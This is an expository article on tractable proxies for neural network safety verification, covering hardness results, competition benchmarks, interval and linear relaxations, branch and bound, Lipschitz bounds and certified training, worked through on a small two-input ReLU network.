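# Tractable Proxies for Verifying Safety Properties That Cannot Be Checked Exactly

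## What is a certified region, and why can its exact size not be computed?

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Testing the trained network on further examples reveals much more about its behavior on those examples than on the inputs between them, where a slight change can flip the output.

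Formal verification tries to close this gap with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks issue turn advisories. An exact proof can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so researchers and developers often use faster proxies: bounds, samples, searches for failures, and training objectives that make a later proof easier. How far to trust a proxy depends on how it relates to the exact answer. Working out that relationship requires some definitions and at least one case where the exact answer is known.

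### Definitions

A *specification* is the precise condition that a system's behaviour must meet to count as safe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) expresses it as a set of unsafe outputs. The network is safe on a region of inputs if no input in the region produces an unsafe output.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for every point of a given region. Refuting it takes a single counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Proving it is harder because the argument has to cover infinitely many points. A *sound* verifier never declares a false property true, and a *complete* verifier always returns a definite answer if it has enough time. Either property is easy to achieve alone (a program that always answers "don't know" is sound), but achieving both takes exponential time.

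A *certified region* is a set of inputs, states or model parameters for which the specification has been proved to hold throughout. States are used when the network controls a physical system, and parameters when the question is how far a developer can change a model before the guarantee no longer holds. A certified region is normally an *inner approximation* of the true safe set, meaning that it lies entirely inside that set and may leave out some safe points. One way to get such a region, used by Koller and colleagues, is to enclose all the inputs that might be unsafe. Everything outside the enclosure is then provably safe, even if the enclosure is much larger than necessary.

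"Verifying a network" can mean deciding whether a region contains any violation, measuring how much of the region is safe, or maximising the size of a safe region of some permitted shape, such as a box around a given input. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, argue that deciding is too coarse for many purposes because a network with one violating input gets the same answer as a network with many. They measure the *violation rate*, the fraction of inputs in the region that are violations. In their toy network with two inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate the specification, a rate of 87.7%.

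### A network small enough to solve by hand

The worked example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2)

Here relu(z), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is the larger of z and 0. It is the most common non-linear step in the verification literature. A ReLU is "on" when its argument is positive and "off" otherwise. The specification is that y is at most 1.

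Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, separated by the diagonals of the input square. Within each quarter, the output is a linear function of the input, so basic geometry is enough to find the safe part.

| Quarter of the square | ReLUs that are on | Output y | Safe if | Safe share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (x1 > x2 and x1 > −x2) | both | 2·x1 | x1 ≤ 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Top (x2 > x1 and x2 > −x1) | relu(x1 + x2) | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 3/4 |
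| Bottom (x2 < x1 and x2 < −x1) | relu(x1 − x2) | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≤ 1 | 3/4 |
| Left (x1 < x2 and x1 < −x2) | none | 0 | always | 1 |

The quarters have equal area, so the safe share of the whole square is the average of the last column, (1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 11/16. The violation rate is 5/16, or about 31%. The safe set is a hexagon with corners at (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1/2, −1/2), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

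For the maximising task, if the region must be a square centred at the origin, the largest safe one has half-width 1/2, because the output on a square of half-width r peaks at 2r, for example at the point (r, 0). This region covers a quarter of the input square, although 11/16 of the input square is safe. A better proof could not increase that coverage, because the limit comes from the shape. If boxes of any position and proportions are allowed, the largest safe one is the left half of the input square (x1 ≤ 0). "The largest safe region" is therefore defined only once the allowed shapes are specified.

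### Why each task becomes hard

The table above also illustrates a general algorithm. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network is linear on the inputs that produce that pattern. Checking whether any of those inputs violates the specification is then a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers solve efficiently. The algorithm repeats this check for every pattern, but k ReLUs allow up to 2^k patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

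Many of those patterns never occur, and a good verifier skips most of the rest, but complexity theory suggests that no method can skip enough of them every time. Katz et al. introduced *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that decides whether a set of linear and ReLU constraints can all hold at once. They applied it to networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu that were about ten times larger than those earlier techniques could analyse. Koller et al. and Marzari et al. both note that the same paper contains a proof that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in polynomial time on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. For neural networks in general, not just ReLU networks, the problem is undecidable.

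The proof turns 3-SAT, the classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true/false values makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause joins three variables with "or", such as "a or b or c". Let each variable be an input to the network, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the example clause, relu(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up these terms counts the failed clauses. A second total adds up x − relu(2x − 1) for every input x. Each of these terms is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, which rules out in-between values. Call an output unsafe if both totals are zero. A violation then exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

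This construction needs only one hidden layer, so the hardness does not depend on having many layers. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that hardness already holds for one-layer networks with simple specifications and minimal demands on the weights. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fixes a gap in an earlier proof that the problem is in NP. Inputs are real numbers, so a counterexample can be checked quickly only if it can be written in a reasonable number of digits, and the earlier proof did not establish such a bound. The expanded version does, and shows that the problem stays in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

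Counting violations is even harder than checking whether any exist. Marzari and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Their encoding matches the formula's solutions to violating inputs one to one, so the two counts are equal. Without such a match, #P-completeness would not follow automatically from NP-completeness. To keep the count finite, they treat inputs as discrete, at the finest resolution a machine can represent, which is harmless in practice. Approximate counting avoids some of the computation, but its answer is only probably correct.

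Finding the largest safe square around a point is at least as hard as deciding whether a given square around that point is safe, because anyone who knew the largest square's half-width could decide by comparing it with the given square's. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry list a closely related problem among those known to be NP-hard, that of finding the smallest adversarial disturbance, or the smallest change to an input that causes a failure.

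When only one number has to be found, maximising it is not much harder than deciding whether a given value is safe. A complete verifier can test half-width 1/2, then 3/4, and continue by bisection; ten calls find the value to within a thousandth. Bisection fails when several sides can move independently. In the worked example, consider the boxes where x1 runs from −1 to u and x2 runs from −(1 − u) to 1 − u, for any u between 0 and 1/2. Every such box is safe, and none can grow on any side without including a violation, but their areas range from 1.5 to 2. A method that pushes the sides outwards until none can move further can stop at any of these boxes, and nothing at the stopping point shows that a larger one exists.

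### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size. A particular network may be easy, and the hard ones may be very unlike those people train.

Ferlez and Shoukry give a theoretical example using shallow networks, which have one ReLU layer followed by a linear one. Each ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space (a line, if there are two inputs). These boundaries cut the space into regions, each with its own on/off pattern, and no other patterns can occur. With two inputs and k ReLUs, there are at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions. Twenty ReLUs therefore give at most 211 regions, although they have about a million combinations of on and off. Ferlez and Shoukry list the regions and solve linear programs on each, and the total time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

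The running time is still exponential in the number of inputs, as it is in the 3-SAT encoding, and an image has thousands of inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry also caution that the number of linear pieces in a deep network can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so rewriting the network in a form that is easy to verify may make it enormous.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. One benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into one-layer ReLU networks, which belong to the family that makes the verification problem NP-complete. Four of the tools solved all 100 instances.

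### What exact verifiers manage in 2026

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool solves the instance if, within the time limit, it proves the property or produces a valid counterexample. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 93.8%. It uses relaxations to bound the worst case quickly, and branch and bound to split a region into parts until it can decide each one. The choice of benchmarks both raises and lowers this percentage. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of two tiny networks on which α,β-CROWN solved everything, and without it the share is 90.9%. But the proposers of several image benchmarks removed the cases that a simple bound could already prove, which made those benchmarks harder. The 93.8% is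 therefore not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on a developer's own network.

The individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
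| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The original verification runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now complete the whole set at under two minutes each.

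The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the contest, and α,β-CROWN proved every property, but some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and more than a third of their instances stayed undecided even though their designers had shrunk them to make them tractable. The safeNLP benchmark is motivated by chatbots that must disclose that they are not human or must avoid harmful medical advice, but the tools verify only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not the language model that turns sentences into vectors for it to sort.

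Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved. This may be a real advance, but the competition's scoring cannot confirm it. A tool loses points for a false "safe" only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which they could find one. A program that always answered "safe" could therefore get a perfect score. The proposers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

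The clearest evidence of the current limit comes from a benchmark of six image classifiers trained specifically to be provable. Before the contest, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about these networks, with 1,000 seconds for each. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and 14% for one network. The contest then used 60 of the questions, including 18 that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38. These networks are small by current standards and about as easy to verify as anyone knows how to make them.

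Many instances can be solved without an exact method. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a standard search for counterexamples, then tries a relaxation once without splitting, and stops if neither settles the instance. It solved 1,551 instances, 46% of the track, so more computationally intensive methods are needed only for the rest.

### Four directions of error

When the exact answer is out of reach, the most useful fact about a proxy is which way it can be wrong.

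Some proxies err only on the safe side, meaning they can make a safe network look unsafe but never the reverse. For example, a relaxation may put the highest possible y on the full square of the worked example at 4, when the true maximum is 2. SuperSimple's bounds are of this type, so it returns "unknown" when they are inconclusive. The drawback is that a bound can be *vacuous*, which means true but too weak to be useful.

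Other proxies err on the optimistic side. A search that finds no failures has still tested only some inputs, so the real worst output may be worse than any it found. SobolBox, an entry in the competition, works this way. It samples the inputs, climbs towards the extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On two benchmarks, with 60 and 32 instances, all its answers matched those of the exact verifiers. On a benchmark of image generators it incurred two penalties, and the counts are consistent with SobolBox calling two properties safe that other tools refuted. An optimistic proxy can be right nearly all the time, but its wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

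A third group can err either way, but with a stated confidence. If a tester draws random inputs and counts the failures, the estimated violation rate may be too high or too low, but the likely error can be bounded statistically. NNV, another entrant, has a method of this type for networks too large for its exact analysis, and this method offers only probabilistic guarantees.

Finally, some proxies have errors of unknown direction. One such proxy estimates the distance to the nearest failure by extending the network's current slope in a straight line, with distance measured as the larger of the changes to x1 and x2. In the worked example, the output at (0.1, 0) is 0.2 and rises at a rate of 2, so the estimated distance is 0.4, which is exact. At (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are off and the slope is zero, so the method predicts no failure at any distance, although the true distance is 0.75. On this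 network, any error makes the estimate too large, because the output always bends upwards. The output of a network that subtracts some of its ReLUs bends both ways, so the estimate can be too large or too small, with nothing to show which. Many training surrogates have the same problem, so they can be very useful for producing a good network but worthless as evidence that it is good.

### Two sampling formulas

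Two results from elementary statistics cover most of the sampling methods. Both assume that the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and that the number of draws is chosen in advance.

Let p be the true violation rate and let p̂ be the share of violations among n random inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

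Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated error probability δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is 18,445 samples. On the worked example, that many random points would put the estimated safe share within 0.01 of 11/16 in at least 95% of repetitions. Sampling is attractive because n doesn't depend on the number of neurons or inputs. A network with a billion ReLUs needs no more samples than one with two, although each sample takes longer to run. The drawback is that n grows as 1/ε², so a margin ten times finer takes a hundred times as many samples, about 1.8 million here.

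The second formula applies when every trial passes. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is below 5% when p is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 3/n. So if all n trials pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. For the same 3,000 trials, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound of 2.2%.

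Sampling is still a slow way to establish that something is very rare. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even then, a violation may exist, and the rate applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials, not to inputs an attacker chooses deliberately.

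## How does a relaxation give a bound that errs on the safe side?

Unlike sampling, a relaxation can sometimes prove that a region contains no violations. It replaces the network with a simpler model that allows every output the real network can produce, and usually many others. If the simpler model has no unsafe output, neither does the network.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest common relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. It starts from the limits on the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the step in terms of each interval's midpoint μ and half-width ρ. For a layer with weights W and bias b, the new values are

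μ′ = Wμ + b and ρ′ = |W|ρ

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the half-width because an uncertain input widens the result by the same amount whether its weight is positive or negative. Next comes the activation function. ReLU never decreases, so the lower limit of its output is relu(lower limit), and likewise for the upper.

In the worked example, the inputs x1 and x2 range over a square centred at 0 with half-width r, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2r and 2r. After the ReLUs, each value lies between 0 and 2r, so IBP bounds the output y between 0 and 4r. The specification requires y ≤ 1, so IBP certifies a half-width of up to 1/4, while the exact limit is 1/2.

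The factor of two arises because the bound assumes both ReLUs can reach 2r at once, when the first reaches it only at x2 = r and the second only at x2 = −r. Each interval is correct on its own, but the intervals omit the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x2. In a deeper network the error compounds, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

In exchange for loose bounds, IBP takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bounds at the last layer, without extra computation, by subtracting a classifier's scores before bounding them. Suppose the two scores are 3a and 2a, where a is a hidden neuron between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately puts their difference between −2 and 3, while subtracting first leaves a, which is between 0 and 1.

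### What a pass and a failure mean

Let M be the true maximum output on a region and U the relaxation's upper bound, so that U ≥ M. If U ≤ 1, then M ≤ 1, which proves the property. If U > 1, M may or may not exceed 1. For example, IBP gives U = 1.6 on the centred square of half-width 0.4 and U = 2.4 on the centred square of half-width 0.6. IBP therefore verifies neither square, but only the larger one contains a violation, since the true maxima are 0.8 and 1.2.

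A bound that fails to prove safety can still help find a counterexample. The verifier of Koller and colleagues takes an extreme unsafe point of the relaxed output set, traces it to a matching input and runs the real network on that input. If the output is unsafe, the input is a genuine counterexample. If not, safety is still undecided and the verifier refines its bound.

The same intervals can also prove that every input in a region violates the property. With x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, IBP puts y between 1.4 and 2.2. Every output the relaxation allows is above 1, so every input in that box is a violation.

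### Linear relaxations and backward substitution

IBP bounds each ReLU with constants. Lines do better because they can rise with the input. Suppose a ReLU's argument z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, so that the ReLU may be on or off (the literature calls such a neuron unstable). The smallest convex shape around this piece of its graph is a triangle:

relu(z) ≥ 0, relu(z) ≥ z, relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

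If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation.

A linear-programming solver can find the worst case over all the triangles at once, but a good bound takes one such program for each hidden neuron. CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids the solver, as does a closely related method called DeepPoly. Both keep just one upper and one lower line per neuron and substitute backwards from the output. On the centred square, this goes as follows:

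1. Both ReLUs have l = −2r and u = 2r, so the upper line is z/2 + r.
2. The output is relu(z1) + relu(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both terms have positive weights, so the upper lines give y ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2r.
3. Substituting the formulas for z1 and z2 gives y ≤ x1 + 2r.
4. Only now do the input limits come in. Since x1 ≤ r, the bound is 3r.

The improvement over IBP comes from step 3, where x2 cancels. IBP inserts the limits at every layer, before any terms can cancel.

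| Method | Upper bound on y | Certified half-width | Share of the input square certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2r | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Linear relaxation | 3r | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| IBP | 4r | 1/4 | 1/16 |

In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat until only the inputs remain. The lines at each hidden layer depend on that layer's own l and u, which CROWN finds with a separate backward pass. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³, which is polynomial but far more than IBP needs.

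A negative weight reverses the roles of the lines. Bounding −relu(z) from above requires a line below relu(z), and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. This rule of thumb is sensible but not always best. For example, the true maximum of relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2) on the centred square is 2r. The rule gives slope 1 and a bound of 3r, while slope 0 gives exactly 2r. IBP also gives 2r, so the method that takes more computation can give a looser bound.

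α-CROWN, a successor, treats these slopes as adjustable parameters and tunes them by gradient ascent. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists it among the core techniques of α,β-CROWN. Every permitted slope gives a true bound, so the tuning can stop at any moment without losing soundness.

The choice of slope already mattered in the original CROWN experiments. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, forces the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. On a seven-layer image classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify changes of up to 0.00169 per pixel on average, compared with 0.00134 for Fast-Lin. This was a 26% improvement, but CROWN took 16.7 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took 9.0.

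### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing different lines cannot improve the 3r bound in the worked example. The upper line is already the top side of the triangle, so 3r is the best bound possible for any method that treats each ReLU using only its own argument z.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a ceiling of this kind applies to a class of methods that includes IBP, CROWN and DeepPoly. Some researchers had worked with the dual problem, a reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. The paper shows that the dual approach has the same ceiling for ReLU and most other common activation functions.

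They then measured how high the ceiling is by solving the linear program for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One set of results, on images of handwritten digits, concerns the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some change of at most ε to each pixel. Attacks and exact solvers can find real errors, which bound this share from below. Relaxations bound it from above, because they count as an error every image they cannot certify. The rows below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

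| Training | ε | Errors found by attack | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

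The solver's column shows a range where the solver reached its one-hour time limit on some images. This makes the comparison less precise, but the relaxation is still loose. In the second row, the true error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 percentage points of the 61.59% bound come from looseness. Solving all those linear programs exactly tightened the bound by only about 10 points compared with the fast method.

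The developers had trained the network in the last row against a relaxed bound. The best relaxation for it comes within three points of the true value, much closer than in the other rows. How loose a relaxation is therefore depends heavily on the network.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to methods that see only z, the weighted sum that enters each ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still treating one neuron at a time, by using the separate inputs to the sum. In the worked example, x1 ≤ r, so

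relu(x1 + x2) ≤ x2 + r and relu(x1 − x2) ≤ r − x2

Adding the two gives the exact bound y ≤ 2r. The paper's experiments suggest the idea also helps on real networks, where its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

A verifier can also constrain several neurons jointly. On the centred square, relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 + r always holds, and this also gives 2r. A large network has too many groups of neurons for a verifier to include every such inequality, but it can add a selected few as *cutting planes*, inequalities that hold for the real network and cut away part of the relaxed set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that two extensions of α,β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, build cutting planes directly into the backward substitution.

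### Branch and bound

A verifier can also keep a loose relaxation and apply it to smaller regions. In the worked example, the left half of the input square (x1 ≤ 0) is safe, but y reaches the limit of 1 at two of its corners. IBP bounds x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 between −2 and 1, so its upper bound on y is 2. The linear relaxation gives 4/3. Both bounds exceed 1, so neither proves that this half is safe.

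Suppose we split the region at x2 = 0. In the upper part, x1 − x2 is never positive, so the second ReLU is off. The first ReLU is at most 1, so IBP's bound on y is 1, which certifies this part. By symmetry, IBP also certifies the lower part, so two runs of the method that needs the least computation prove something that one run of the better method could not.

The choice of split matters. If the verifier instead keeps cutting along x1, one strip always touches the line x1 = 0, with x2 still ranging from −1 to 1. IBP's bound on that strip stays at 2, so the procedure never ends.

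For ReLU networks, verifiers can avoid this risk by splitting the problem into one branch where a neuron's ReLU is on and another where it is off. Once every unstable ReLU in a branch has a fixed state, a linear program can decide whether the property holds there. This makes the method complete, but in the worst case it must check every on/off pattern of those ReLUs. Good bounds reduce the work by proving the property on many branches before all their ReLUs are fixed.

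Each split makes the limits on other neurons out of date. On the left half, in the branch where the first ReLU is on, x1 + x2 ≥ 0. If the verifier still uses the old interval from −2 to 1 for x1 − x2, its linear bound stays at 4/3 and it cannot verify the branch. Recomputing every neuron's limits after every split would fix this, but it is slow.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with less computation by using the new constraint to shrink the input box. Since x1 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x2 cannot be negative. Then x1 − x2 is at most 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and the bound falls to 1. In the other branch, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, which completes the proof.

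The verifier can also use the output bound to shrink the input box. On the centred square of half-width 0.45, the true maximum is 0.9 but the linear relaxation gives 1.35. The relaxation's bound is y ≤ x1 + 0.9, so y can exceed 1 only where x1 > 0.1, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. A second pass on the remaining box raises that threshold to 0.344. A third pass gives an upper bound of 0.994, which certifies the square without any splits. Koller and colleagues do something similar with zonotopes, a type of symmetric polytope that can record how neurons depend on the same inputs.

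Zhou and colleagues report that clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% in the best case. It also saved a lot of time per subproblem. For a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, they report that refreshing the limits took 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds to propagate them again. A more thorough version of clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and had a mean error of 0.00085. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds for an error of 0.0007, even when they stopped it after ten iterations.

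### Tightness and running time on barrier functions

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) tests this combination of linear bounds and splitting on control problems. A *control barrier function* assigns a number to every state of a physical system. If the function is valid, every state with a number of zero or more is safe, and the controller can keep the system among these states forever if it starts in one of them. Developers can train a neural network to act as such a function, but they must then prove that it is valid.

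The proof needs bounds on the network's gradient as well as its output, because the gradient determines whether the output rises or falls as the system moves. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound each matrix with linear functions, then combine these bounds using standard linear bounds for the product of two uncertain quantities. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and run two tests on each piece, one that can prove the condition and one that can refute it. If neither succeeds, they split the piece across its longest edge and test the new pieces.

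They compared the method with dReal, a solver that works with the nonlinear formulas directly, and gave both the same trained networks.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | State space certified | Regions examined | Time | dReal's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 100% | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 100% | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
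| 64, 64, 8 | 100% | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not available |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not available |

The relaxation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two problems that dReal finished. Part of the speedup probably comes from hardware, since linear bounds run well on a graphics card, although the card used here was an old one with 6 GB of memory.

Every row reaches 100%, so the looseness of the bounds shows in the number of regions instead. Networks with the same two layers of 64 neurons needed from about 1,400 to three million regions. The systems have only two to four state variables, and splitting takes much more computation as that number grows. The method needed the smallest regions where the barrier function, or the condition on its rate of change, was close to zero, because the true margin there is small and even a slightly loose bound fails.

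### Lipschitz bounds

Another family of bounds limits how quickly the output can change. A function's *Lipschitz constant* L is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. If the output at some input is a margin m below the safety limit, every input within a distance m/L is safe. Overestimating L shrinks that distance, so the error is on the safe side. Once a developer has a value for L, certifying another input takes one run of the network and a division.

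The simplest estimate of the Lipschitz constant multiplies the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, and a ReLU never stretches one. In the worked example, with distance measured as the larger of the changes to x1 and x2, both norms are 2, so the estimate is 4, although the true constant is 2. On the centred square, this gives the same 4r as IBP. With ordinary straight-line distance, each norm is √2 and the product is 2, which is exact in this case. The product is usually too large because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most, and the excess multiplies with depth.

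Even the exact constant can give a loose bound for a particular input. At (−0.5, 0) the margin is 1, so the constant of 2 certifies a distance of 0.5, although the actual distance is 0.75. The bound is loose because the constant describes the steepest part of the network, and the output around this point is flat.

LipSDP, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), gets a tighter estimate from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. When a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δa between 0 and Δz, so Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0. The program searches for a weighted sum of these inequalities that bounds the change in the network's output.

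A small case shows how this works. With x1 fixed at 0, the worked example becomes relu(x2) + relu(−x2), which is just |x2|. Its true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is √2 × √2 = 2. Let d be the change in x2, and let p and q be the changes in the two ReLUs. Then

d² − (p + q)² = (d − p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q)

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are the ReLU inequalities, each multiplied by 2. None of them can be negative, so the change in output, p + q, is never larger in size than d. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, 1.

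Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general. LipSDP runs in polynomial time, but its matrix constraint covers every neuron at once, which takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Xue and colleagues split this constraint into smaller ones with no loss of accuracy. The original LipSDP paper offers a cruder shortcut that cuts the network into blocks, estimates each block separately and multiplies the results, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying norms. Despite such improvements, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

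Zhang and colleagues compared the two families directly. Fast-Lip bounds the Lipschitz constant only near the input in question, which should make its bound tighter than one based on a global constant. On the seven-layer image classifier, Fast-Lip certified changes of 0.00008 per pixel in 20.3 seconds, while CROWN certified changes of 0.00169, about twenty times as large, in 16.7 seconds. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the changes CROWN certified were just under four times as large as Fast-Lip's.

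## Why train against a surrogate that is looser, or not even sound?

How loose a bound is depends on the network as well as the bounding method, so a developer can train the network to make the bound tighter, which is called *certified training*. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any allowed change to an input can cause. But finding that maximum is as hard as exact verification, and training would have to do it millions of times.

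Training commonly uses one of two substitutes for the exact worst-case loss. *Adversarial training* estimates it from below by attacking each training example, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. *Certified training* uses a relaxation to bound the worst-case loss from above, then adjusts the weights to lower that bound.

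The worked example shows what this does to a network. Suppose one weight, a, is trainable:

y = relu(x1 + a·x2) + relu(x1 − a·x2)

The original network has a = 1. On the centred square of half-width r, the true maximum is 2r for every a between 0 and 1, but the IBP bound is 2(1 + a)r. Lowering the bound pushes a to 0, where IBP is exact and certifies a half-width of 1/2 instead of 1/4. But the network is now 2·relu(x1), which ignores x2. If the task needed x2, this change would make the network less accurate and easier to verify without making it safer.

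### The paradox of certified training

A tighter bound should avoid some of this waste. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this by training the same small image classifier with five relaxations. The images were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured tightness separately by counting how many images each relaxation could certify, across a range of radii, on a fixed network with ordinary training.

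| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (IBP's limits at unstable ReLUs, exact formulas elsewhere) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (IBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel lines, like Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP (R) beat it by 0.7 points.

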